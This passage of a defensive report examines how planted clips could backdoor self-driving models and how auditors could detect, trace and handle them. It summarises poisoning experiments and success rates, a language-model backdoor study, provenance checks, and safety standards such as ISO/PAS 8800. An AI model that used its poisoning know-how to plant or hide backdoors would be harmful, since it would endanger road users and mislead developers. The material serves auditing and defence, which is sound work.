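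Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial language models receive. Developers of driving models can't rely on this protection, because planted clips that stay in the dataset will reintroduce the backdoor each time the model is retrained on it.

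### Shares of altered data in driving experiments

Research on driving models usually reports the share of altered data. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about traffic scenes from DriveLM, a public dataset. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) fine-tuned a video world model on nuScenes. The model predicts how a scene will develop and passes that prediction to a path planner.

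Two other experiments used simpler data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained driving programs in the MetaDrive simulator. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and a score for each one. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues, in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, trained a program to recognise objects from point clouds, the kind of data a laser scanner produces. They tested it with and without augmentation, which here meant training on synthetic shapes from a generator.

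| Experiment | What counted as success | Share altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first setting | Needlessly long answer | 5% | 2.87% |
| | | 20% | 70.92% |
| Liu and colleagues, second setting | Needlessly long answer | 5% | 0.68% |
| | | 20% | 61.15% |
| Shuai and colleagues | Predicted video leaves out a road user | 2.5% | 86.2% |
| | | 5% | 92.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Car fails to complete its drive | 10% | 56% to 100% |
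| Lazrag and colleagues, no augmentation | Additional missed objects | 10% | 1.2% |
| | | 40% | 5.8% |
| Lazrag and colleagues, with augmentation | Additional missed objects | 10% | 6.4% |
| | | 40% | 17.6% |

These results do not suggest a common threshold. Altering 5% of the data had almost no effect on the question-answering model and a very large effect on the video model. The rates also measure different outcomes, since a long answer could delay a decision but is not itself a dangerous manoeuvre.

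The figures for the question-answering model may not be fully reliable. The paper lists identical success rates for two variants of the attack at 5%, 15% and 20% planted data, but different ones at 10%. Separately trained models would rarely agree to two decimal places at three different shares, so the table may contain a copying error or report some runs twice. The overall trend, a steep rise in success between 5% and 15%, is plausible.

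In the nuScenes experiment, a model trained without altered data also left out the road user in 18.8% of tests, so the attack added less than the headline rates suggest. In the more serious failure, the planner kept going as well. This happened in 70.0% of tests at the 2.5% share and 86.2% at the 5% share, compared with 12.5% for the clean model. All but one of the rates in the main test are close to whole multiples of 1/80, which suggests about 80 test cases. If so, the difference between 86.2% and 92.5% in the table is only five cases.

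The simulator results varied with the learning method. The table shows the algorithm that drove best in MetaDrive, whose clean version failed 0% to 23% of its drives. The researchers also tested behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions and is closer to how many learned driving systems train. With the same 10% share of planted data, it failed 90% of drives on the easiest task, compared with 21% for a clean version. On the hardest task the figures were 31% and 25%, too close to tell apart with 100 drives each. Raising the share from 10% towards 40% caused more failures but also made the car drive worse when not under attack, which would make the problem easier to notice. More complex patterns needed a higher share.

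The point clouds came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed shapes, and the program had to distinguish only two classes of object. The attack's success rates look low partly because of how Lazrag and colleagues calculated them. They divided the number of additional missed objects by all 600 test objects, but only 300 belonged to the affected class, so the rate could never exceed 50%. A rate of 17.6% means the program missed about 106 more of those 300 objects.

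Augmentation made the attack about three to five times as successful, although some earlier studies suggested it would dilute altered data. The experiment used only one generator and is weak evidence about synthetic driving video. Still, a developer who makes seven synthetic versions of every clip, as in the system described earlier, could turn 250 planted clips into 2,000. An auditor should check the original clips before augmentation and record which synthetic clips came from each one.

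### Comparing shares with counts

None of these four experiments kept the number of altered examples fixed while adding clean data, so they cannot show whether a driving model responds to the number of altered examples or to their share of the dataset. Repeating the language-model study's experiment with driving data would help settle this, for example by training on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million clips with the same group of planted clips in each.

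The percentages can also make the altered groups sound larger than they were. In the nuScenes experiment, a 2.5% share was 853 altered windows (short sequences of eight frames) in each pass through the data, and a 5% share was 1,707. In a dataset of 10 million clips, 2.5% would be 250,000 clips. Both percentages seem to count the validation data in the total. The altered windows made up about 3.0% and 6.1% of the 28,130 training windows.

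The number of separate scenes was smaller still, because the windows overlapped. The altered windows for the 2.5% setting came from 744 altered images, or 186 sequences at four altered images each. That is fewer than the 250 clips in the running example, though the comparison is rough because a full training run made 20 passes through a small dataset and so used altered windows about 17,000 times. Still, an attack that alters a seemingly high percentage of the data may require only a few hundred scenes.

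For the point clouds, 10% was 150 or 300 files, depending on whether the percentage is of the affected class or of both classes. The papers on the question-answering model and the simulated driver give their main results as percentages, without the number of altered examples behind each one.

The planted share also depends on which part of the data a developer trains on. If a developer first trained on everything and then fine-tuned on the dusk scenes, the planted share would rise from 0.0025% in the first stage to 2.5% in the second, which is the lower of the two shares in the nuScenes experiment. Small fine-tuning sets therefore need the closest checks.

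### The cost of inspecting clips at random

Suppose reviewers watch clips chosen at random and recognise every planted one. Each clip has a 250 in 10 million chance of being planted, so the chance of missing them all after n clips is:

(1 − 250/10,000,000)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = log(0.05) / log(0.999975) ≈ 120,000

The number of clips to inspect depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a percentage of the dataset or only a few hundred clips:

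| Planted clips among 10 million | Clips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500,000 (5%) | 59 |
| 250,000 (2.5%) | 119 |
| 100,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 500 | 60,000 |
| 250 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 |

One reviewer could detect a 5% share of planted data in an afternoon. By contrast, watching 120,000 ten-second clips would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, with one camera view and no pauses.

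Even this is optimistic. If reviewers recognised only one planted clip in five, they would need to watch about 600,000 clips. Finding one planted clip might not reveal the group either. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five, enough to notice a resemblance, reviewers would need to watch about 366,000 clips, again assuming that they recognised every planted one.

An auditor who knows where to look can watch far fewer clips. Among the 10,000 dusk scenes, about 120 random clips give a 95% chance of including a planted one. Without a suspect scene, the auditor would have to check every group. If the dataset had a thousand groups of 10,000, that would again mean watching 120,000 clips. Random viewing is therefore most useful after a statistical test has narrowed the search.

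### Choosing a target size

Until someone runs the fixed-number experiment on driving models, an auditor is safer planning for a small count than for a percentage. If attackers turn out to need a fixed percentage of the data, the audit will have been stricter than necessary. But if 250 clips are enough and the auditor looks only for groups that make up 1% of the data, the audit could miss a harmful group 400 times smaller than the groups it was designed to find.

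For a dataset of 10 million clips, a reasonable target would be to detect a planted group of about 100. This is below the 250 examples that worked in the main language-model experiment, in case driving models learn from fewer. Retraining experiments on the developer's own model could justify raising or lowering this planning figure. The earlier estimates suggest that the spectral test could detect 100 planted clips when run within groups of similar scenes, but not when run across the whole dataset.

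Auditors may also miss a planted group that is large enough to find by size. Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoning of language-model fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Auditors therefore also need provenance records and tests of the trained model.

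## Deciding whether a flagged cluster was planted

Suppose an audit has flagged the 250 clips in the running example. Even if the tests have ruled out chance, the clips could still have an innocent source, such as a safety test, a delivery route or a dangerous street, and the video may not show which.

### Planted cues and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about what the data should look like, no method can tell a planted cue from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, without changing the labels. Although every altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, a classifier trained on the resulting dataset tended to answer "cat" when shown a picture of something else with a hat added.

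Their other example involves no tampering. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this like any backdoor, but the dataset contains no planted pictures for an audit to find. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 such weaknesses in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model, and attributes them mainly to the make-up of the training data. In one model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

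Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort the usual ones into four families:

| Assumption | How defences use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples have distinctive features inside a network | Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for a separate group | An attacker who knows the method can avoid forming one |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Software searches for small changes that flip the model's answer | The trigger may be a hat |
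| Planted examples do not help the model with clean ones | Software removes examples that don't help with the rest | Correctly labelled planted examples may help |
| Useful natural features occur in more examples than an attacker can alter | Several models train on separate parts of the data and vote | Many useful features are rare |

Driving data clearly breaks the assumption about common features, since developers collect rare hazards precisely because the model needs them.

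Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the planted cue affects the model more strongly than any natural feature found in the same number of examples. They define strength as the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k such examples. The output measures how much higher the model scores the example's label than the alternatives. For the planted clips, it could be how much higher the model scores maintaining speed than other actions when a person steps out between vans.

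In each of eight experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random parts of the data, usually half of it. They fitted formulas that predict a model's output on one picture from the other pictures in its training set, then used software to search for groups of pictures that raised each other's outputs the most. They deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one experiment) and retrained the models. The retrained models correctly classified 83% to 85% of pictures containing the trigger, compared with 11% to 76% before the deletion.

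The method works, but a competing method that assumes training on planted examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones scored higher on those pictures in six of the eight experiments. Deleting a tenth of the data also removes many clean pictures. Where only 1.5% of the data was planted, at least 85% of the deleted pictures had to be clean. A strong effect on the model also does not show intent. A few hundred genuine clips of horse riders might strongly affect a driving model because the dataset has no other examples of horses.

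### What records outside the images add

This argument is about examples and their labels. An auditor of driving data may also have upload logs, vehicle histories and recordings from other cars. These help because planted data may differ from other engineered data only in who knew about it, as with the twenty takes of the dummy and the van.

Using such records adds assumptions, for example that nobody altered the server log. An auditor can test that assumption by comparing the log with backups or a supplier's copy, but has no way to test a general assumption about what all natural driving looks like.

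The argument still applies in full if a contractor stages the scene on a real street with a real car, because the clocks, positions and sensor files will all be consistent. Only evidence about people, such as payments, messages or work orders, could show that it was staged.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the earlier work by Khaddaj and colleagues. It proves that any effective attack of a certain kind can be detected with better odds than guessing. The test ranks a new example by how unusual it is compared with a reference dataset. If the order of the examples carries no information, at least 90% of new examples should fall inside a range set at the 90% level. With two independent datasets, a new example should fall inside both ranges at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A lower figure means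 one of the assumptions is false, which the researchers use as a sign of poisoning.

The proof assumes that the source was clean at some earlier time, which is the kind of extra knowledge Khaddaj and colleagues consider necessary. It also covers only classification and attacks that alter existing items, whereas the clips in the running example are new items and a driving model learns a trajectory. A fleet's data also changes with every season and software release, so the order of the data does carry information.

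### Base rates

Even strong evidence can leave planting unlikely if very few flagged clusters are planted. Suppose the figure is 1 in 1,000, and an auditor finds evidence that is 100 times likelier with planted data than with innocent data. The odds of planting before the evidence are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 100 gives:

odds = 100/999 ≈ 0.10

probability = 100/(100 + 999) ≈ 9%

To see the same result in whole numbers, suppose that 100 of 100,000 flagged clusters are planted and the other 99,900 are innocent. If the evidence turns up in half of the planted clusters and 0.5% of the innocent ones, the auditor will see it in 50 planted clusters and about 500 innocent ones.

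A second piece of evidence, independent of the first and also 100 times as likely if the data was planted, would raise the probability to about 91%. Real evidence is rarely so independent. For example, one broken computer at a depot may cause both a late bulk upload and missing vehicle records. If the auditor already knew about the bulk upload, and the missing records were then only three times as likely if the data was planted, the probability would be 23%.

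The starting figure also matters, and no published count of planted clusters in driving datasets provides one. An auditor can try several:

| Share of flagged clusters that are planted | Probability after evidence 100 times likelier | Probability after evidence 10,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

A tiny p-value doesn't provide these ratios. The Poisson test on the 270 clips of the exact scene ruled out independent random events at the expected rate. But a logged safety test could produce the same 270 clips, so the count barely helps the auditor tell whether someone planted them or staged them openly. To separate those explanations, the auditor needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other.

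### Tracing the cluster to its source

It makes sense to look for an innocent cause first, because most flagged clusters probably have one and the search takes little effort. The auditor checks collection requests, test schedules, trigger changes, synthetic-data jobs and other ordinary sources of repetition. A good explanation should account for the details of the clips as well as their number. A request for clips of pedestrians at dusk might explain 250 extra clips from the right cars in the right month, but it would not explain why the cars kept their speed in all of them. If a test team says it staged the scenes, its vehicle list and booking dates should match the files. Failing to find an innocent cause is weaker evidence than finding one, because teams forget to log things.

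The auditor next checks provenance by tracing each clip back through every program that changed it, to the account that uploaded it, the vehicle and the original sensor files. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes making such records hard to forge by listing cryptographic hashes of datasets, software and models in a manifest. The manifest cannot show whether someone staged a scene before the hash was computed, and an insider with valid credentials could add a bad file through the normal process.

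If the vehicle was in a workshop that evening, the clip's record must be wrong, though the cause might be a reused vehicle number. If all 250 clips came through one contractor's account, the auditor should examine everything else that account delivered. Missing originals are weak evidence of planting if half of all clips from that year have also lost theirs, but much stronger evidence if nearly every other clip still has its original. A complete record makes tampering after the recording less likely, but the scene could still have been staged.

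The auditor can then compare the clips with independent recordings. If another car drove down the same street within ten minutes for 5% of the planted clips, the auditor would have about a dozen comparisons. If the other cars recorded an empty kerb where the planted clips show two parked vans, then the footage, or its recorded place or time, is wrong. Roadside cameras and weather stations can provide further checks. The comparison recordings should come from a different supplier and reach the auditor by a different route, since someone who altered one contractor's clips may have altered the rest of its delivery too. Agreement between the recordings suggests that the scene took place, but doesn't explain why the pedestrian stepped out.

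Experts should view the clips after these checks, when they know what to measure. To reduce bias, the auditor can mix the 250 clips with 250 genuine ones and not tell reviewers which are which. Watching all 500 once would take about 83 minutes. Road-safety specialists can judge whether a driver could have reacted. At 50 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a driver who needs a second to react would reach a pedestrian who appeared 10 metres ahead before braking. If the pedestrian appeared 25 metres ahead, the same driver, braking hard, would slow to about 22 km/h before reaching them.

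The lack of braking is much less suspicious if most of the clips are like the 10-metre case, but it is hard to explain as ordinary carelessness if the pedestrians appear 25 metres ahead and no driver reacts. Reviewers may also recognise the same actor in supposedly unrelated streets. They cannot clear the clips just because each one looks natural, since the altered cat pictures looked plausible too.

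### Training with and without the cluster

The auditor next tests whether the clips would change how the car drives. The auditor trains some models on the full dataset, some without the 250 clips, and some without 250 randomly chosen dusk clips as a control, then tests them all on people stepping out between vans, in simulation or with a dummy on a test track. Counting how often the car fails to slow down is better than relying on a detection score, because a model can score better on detection and still drive worse.

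The test needs many scenes. If the car fails to slow in 4% of them when its model is trained with the cluster and 1% when it is trained without it, 100 scenes would give about four failures against one, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 scenes, it would be about 40 against 10. Each version also needs several training runs, since results vary between runs even on the same data. To save money, a developer could start from a model saved before the suspicious clips arrived and train it further with and without them, but the clips might have a different effect than in a full run, where they would be mixed in from the beginning.

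| Result of removing the cluster | Likely meaning | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down more often | The clips taught it not to slow down | They may still be genuine clips of careless drivers |
| No clear change | The clips had little effect | Other clips teach the same fault, or the test scenes lack the cue |
| The car slows down less often | The clips were useful | Someone may still have added them secretly |
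| Removing the control clips has the same effect | The change comes from having less data or from random variation | The cluster may have a smaller effect of its own |

To avoid missing a cue, the auditor should include test scenes that closely resemble the planted clips. If every planted van has the same blue stripe, tests with plain white vans may show no effect.

If removing the flagged clips improves the model, that is strong evidence that the clips were harmful, but no evidence that someone planted them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes models of computer code that learn backdoor-like shortcuts from biased but non-malicious training data. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden faults in AI models, reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of model. According to its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and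 colleagues, 2026), such natural faults blur the distinction between a flawed model and one that somebody attacked.

Finding no change after removal can be just as misleading. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) proves that when a model is trained on data from several contributors, a second copy of the planted data can hide the effect of the first. If some model can fit both the clean and the planted data perfectly, the best models are the same whatever the proportions, as long as some of each remains, so removing one bad contributor changes nothing if another supplied the same data. The proof assumes ideal training and clean data that does not contradict the planted data. The 1,730 genuine clips in which the car slows down might contradict the planted clips, unless the planted clips contain a cue that the genuine ones lack.

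The better method for tracing planted data can depend on the type of attack. In one experiment, attackers planted wrong labels on a narrow type of picture. An older method, which makes the model forget one contributor's data at a time, found 40% of the malicious contributors when there were two among 20, and none when there were eight. UTrace, which compares the change each training example makes to the model with the change that would produce the observed error, found 96% when there were two and 60% when there were eight. Against a conventional backdoor, the older method found every malicious contributor, while UTrace found 89% when there were two and 43% when there were eight. But the older method also wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of innocent contributors in the backdoor tests, against a target of 0.1%.

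Khaddaj and colleagues had a similar problem when 5% of their pictures were planted. Random halves of the data still contained so many planted pictures that a few more or fewer made no difference to the models trained on them, so the planted cue appeared to have no strength. Training on 30% of the data instead of half made the cue's strength detectable again. An auditor should therefore remove the whole suspicious cluster and search for related clips before concluding that the cluster was harmless.

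One way to find related clips is to start from the model's mistake. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a bad output to the training examples that contributed most to it, and reports that retraining without the entire planted set removes the attack. An earlier method, Poison Forensics, repeatedly groups the training examples and discards groups that seem unrelated to the mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Poison Forensics works less well on unbalanced data. This is a concern for driving datasets, where ordinary clips vastly outnumber those of any particular hazard.

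### AI agents as provenance auditors

Tracing thousands of flagged clusters by hand would be slow, so developers may want to give some of the work to AI agents, which are programs that can search for information and run their own analyses. In July 2026, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah reported in *Distributed Denial of Science* how well agents audited scientific datasets. For each of five topics, they altered published data to make two versions that supported opposite false conclusions. They put these on data-sharing sites, in private folders that looked public to the agents, and asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research the topics.

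Agents repeated the false findings without reservation in 49.6% of the first 450 runs and flagged a problem with the data in only 6%. Some questioned the genuine dataset because of criticism in the notes attached to the altered one. A human auditor could make the same mistake by trusting notes supplied with a suspicious delivery.

A second set of 450 runs compared three instructions:

| Instruction | Flagged a problem | Repeated the false findings without reservation |
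|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 8% | not stated |
| Act as a careful, critical scientist | 31% | 17% |
| The same, plus a five-part provenance audit | 77% | 0% |

Even with the audit, agents used the altered data in 40% of those runs, and some false results survived, with caveats, in 8.7%. The agents attributed the problem to deliberate manipulation in 59% of runs and to honest mistakes in most of the other runs where they flagged a problem. Counting an alarm from any of the three agents as a detection would have raised the detection rate from 77% to 96%, so separate reviewers may be worthwhile.

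The researchers also measured how well each part of the audit predicted the agent's final high-risk rating. An odds ratio of 10 for a part would mean that a worse result on it multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by ten, with the other parts held constant.

| Part of the audit | Odds ratio | Nearest equivalent for driving clips |
|---|---|---|
| Compare related datasets | about 648 | Compare recordings from other cars |
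| Look for statistical anomalies | about 145 | Test frequency, timing and variation |
| Find credible papers that use the data | about 33 | Find test reports or records of earlier use |
| Check downloads, stars and citations | about 30 | Check the supplier's history |
| Consider deliberate manipulation | no figure given | Ask who could have added the clips and why |

Comparing related datasets and looking for anomalies had by far the strongest predictive weight. But the agents based their final rating on the same five parts, so the ratios show what influenced the agents, not how accurate each check was. They can't be used as likelihood ratios in a base-rate calculation. The researchers did not test the audit with individual parts removed, which would have better shown which parts it needs.

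The audit also advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases, which the researchers reported as a 2% false-alarm rate. All three datasets contained real statistical anomalies. If 1 in 1,000 of the clusters checked were planted, an audit with these detection and false-alarm rates would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct one.

One of the study's five topics was the safety of self-driving cars, but the agents worked with tables of crash records, not driving data such as video or sensor recordings. The other four topics also used tables, and Gyevnár and colleagues note that planted data in pictures or text may be harder to detect.

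### Keeping, down-weighting, quarantining or deleting

A developer often has to act before knowing whether the clips were planted. Let p be the probability that they were, H the harm of training on planted clips, and L the loss from leaving out genuine ones. Leaving the clips out has the lower expected cost when:

p > L / (H + L)

If H is 50 times L, the threshold is about 2%, so a 9% probability is enough to leave them out. If H and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. These values are rough judgements, but they help explain why two clusters with the same evidence may need different treatment.

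L is small for the 250 planted clips because the 1,730 clips in which the car slows down would remain. Even if the 250 were genuine, a developer might not want the model to copy those drivers. Deleting all 2,000 clips of such events would be much worse, because the model would lose nearly every example of the correct response.

A dataset might contain 300 clips of wheelchair users crossing a dark road outside a hospital, nearly all from one shuttle van. Several tests would flag them because they share a place, a vehicle and a time of day. If the dataset has only a dozen similar clips from elsewhere, deleting the 300 could leave a car trained on it much worse at recognising wheelchair users in the dark.

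| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Records explain the cluster and tests show no harm | The explanation is false or the test missed the cue |
| Down-weight | The clips are probably genuine but too numerous | Planted clips may still have an effect |
| Quarantine | The investigation is unfinished | The model temporarily lacks useful examples |
| Delete | The clips are harmful or false, and the developer has better examples | The developer may lose a real hazard or the evidence |

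Giving the 250 clips a tenth of their normal weight would make them count as 25. The share of these events in which the car doesn't slow down would fall from 13.5% to about 2.5%. This may be enough unless the planted clips share a distinctive cue. Differentially private training limits the influence of individual examples more systematically, but Esfandiari and colleagues point out that it currently produces less capable models.

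Quarantine is usually the best choice while it is uncertain whether a cluster was planted. The developer removes the clips from training and testing but keeps the originals, logs and hashes where the suspected contributor cannot change them. Meanwhile, it can collect new examples of the same hazard from another supplier or on a test track. Once it has enough, it can leave out the suspicious clips without making the model worse at handling the hazard. The quarantine needs a review date, because if the clips show real hazards and are forgotten, they have in effect been deleted.

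Accusing a supplier requires stronger evidence than quarantining its clips. Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners. If the probability of planting is 9%, about ten in eleven accusations would be wrong.

Deleting clips from the dataset also does not change a model already trained on them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats repairing such a model and finding planted data as separate kinds of defence. Reese and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to remove a hidden fault completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Where possible, the developer should return to a version saved before the clips were added, retrain it without them, and repeat the tests with vans and pedestrians before putting the model on the road.

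## What a data audit contributes to the safety case

After dealing with suspicious clips, a developer still has to show that the car is safe to use. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start from a hazard, state what the vehicle must do to avoid it, and break that requirement into smaller claims until a test or a record can support each one. A data audit supports one of these smaller claims.

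For the running example, one branch of the argument might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Running example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a person who steps out between parked vans |
| Claim about the vehicle | The car brakes as soon as it can see the person |
| Requirement for the model | Its planned path starts to slow within 0.5 seconds of the person coming into view, in at least 99% of test scenes |
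| Data requirement about gaps | The training set has at least 1,500 clips in which a car slows down for such a person |
| Data requirement about tampering | The training set has no planted group of 100 or more clips |
| Evidence | A count of clips for the first data requirement, an audit for the second |

The two data requirements need separate evidence. The training set has 1,730 clips in which the car slows down for a person stepping out between vans, so it would meet the first requirement even if it still contained all 250 planted clips.

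### The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives developers a framework for arguing that the AI in a vehicle is safe. It leaves hazard analysis to other vehicle-safety standards and sets no detailed limits for products, on the grounds that AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for BSI, the British standards body, sets out the data requirements in Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800. The developer must define a life cycle for its datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining it after the car is on sale. It must look for dataset insufficiencies (shortcomings in the data that could make the AI system break a safety requirement) and their root causes. It must then write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce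 those shortcomings, and link these requirements to the AI system's safety requirements.

Abbaspour and other Qualcomm engineers describe the life cycle in more detail. The developer writes the requirements, then designs, builds, verifies, validates and maintains the dataset. Verification checks the dataset against its written requirements, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, 10,000 perfectly labelled motorway images could pass verification but fail validation if the car will drive in cities.

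Abbaspour and colleagues also describe four ways to carry out the safety analysis:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), reviewers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. "No" might lead them to notice that the dataset has no pedestrians at night.
- Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and works back to possible causes.
- Failure mode and effects analysis starts from one possible failure, such as a labelling error, and works forward to its consequences.
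- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe actions that arise from the way parts of a system interact, even if no single part has failed.

All four can cover tampering, but only if the analyst thinks to include it. Traditional HAZOP lists also include "more", "early" and "late", which fit the tests for excess clips and odd upload times. In a fault tree, the entry "model learned not to slow down" could have two branches, one for too few braking clips and one for planted clips. An analyst who draws only the first will ask for more data but not for a search for suspicious groups of clips.

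### Tracing a requirement to a check

Hawkins works through an example in which a network finds road signs in camera images. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use that limit to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and allow an error of at most 1.2 metres in a sign's position.

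The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the network shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the network must be right in more than 99% of such frames, but a careless reader could take it to allow false detections in up to 99% of them. A review of the wording, which Abbaspour and colleagues put first among their test methods, should catch this kind of mistake.

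The engineers then turn the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which depends on how many signs the network finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it places its boxes. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. Five data requirements follow from this:

| Data requirement | Check in the example |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the car's own camera would record | The camera differs, but has comparable performance and the same resolution |
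| All signs occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that the UK does not use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Staff receive training, and reviewers check a random sample |
| Every sign has the same number of examples | Staff merge rare wildlife signs into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs |
| The data covers each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Staff find too little heavy rain and add synthetic images |

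The last requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. The listed conditions have 1,728 possible combinations, or 74,304 when each is paired with each of the 43 sign classes, and the dataset has only about 52,000 images. The developer would have to rule out many combinations as impossible or generate a lot of synthetic images.

These checks would probably not expose planted data. Suppose someone added 250 pictures of stop signs with paper notes stuck to them and labelled them as speed-limit signs, as in the activation-clustering experiment described earlier. The pictures could come from a suitable camera, show a sign that the UK uses and have perfectly drawn boxes. A reviewer who checked 200 random images would have about a 62% chance of seeing at least one planted picture, but would probably take the label for an ordinary mistake, correct it and move on.

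ISO/PAS 8800 has a broader requirement for testing the finished system. According to Hawkins, verification must give confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is unintended functionality, whoever caused it. But the team in the example tests conditions such as fog and partly hidden signs, so it would find this backdoor only if one of the obstructions happened to look like the paper notes.

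The dataset requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues are simpler, and software could check most of them. One requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set. Another requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 fails if only 9,500 have labels. The check would find the 1,500 unlabelled images but not the 250 planted clips, which would count towards the minimum if they had labels.

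A third requirement accepts a labelled pedestrian only if at most 70% of the person is hidden. This limit could do harm in the running example, because a person stepping out from behind a van is almost entirely hidden at first. If the developer deleted every frame above the limit, the model would have no examples from the moment when an early reaction helps most.

A requirement about tampering can be just as exact. For example, the dataset might pass only if an audit leaves no group of 100 or more clips unexplained and finds at least 90% of the test groups hidden in the data.

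### Which standards cover deliberate tampering

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The list does not include attacks. Of the nine dataset properties that Abbaspour and colleagues take from the document's data clause, integrity and traceability come closest to covering tampering. A developer can support both with file hashes and upload logs, but hashes and logs would not expose a scene that a contractor staged with a real car.

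Four other documents are relevant to a safety case for a self-driving car. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the road. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for machine learning. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity.

| Document | What the developer has to consider about data | Deliberate tampering |
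|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Whether gaps in the data leave the system unable to handle some situations | Outside its scope, which excludes cybersecurity threats |
| AMLAS | Whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | No separate test for it, though an auditor could treat it as a question of accuracy |
| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case justifies the choice and quality of training and test data | The safety case needs a security plan, but the standard does not prescribe a search for planted clips |
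| ISO/SAE 21434 | Which assets an attacker could damage, how, and with what result | Its main subject, but the focus is on the vehicle's electronics, so the developer has to add the training data to the analysis |

Safety engineers look for gaps and errors in the dataset, while security engineers protect the car's computers and connections, so both teams can miss planted clips. The safety case should name one person responsible for addressing the risk of tampered training data. Otherwise, each team may assume that the other has dealt with it.

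Some newer documents cover the two subjects together. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex on "Safety and cybersecurity for AI" in ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving. ISO describes that annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft European standard for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* discusses how attackers compromise training data and how cryptography and dataset analysis can help protect it.

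### Binding rules and guidance

These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. The most important new law is a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which would let countries approve such vehicles under common rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, but the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice of 30 July, with the provisional number 185. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027. If it passes, it takes effect at once, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

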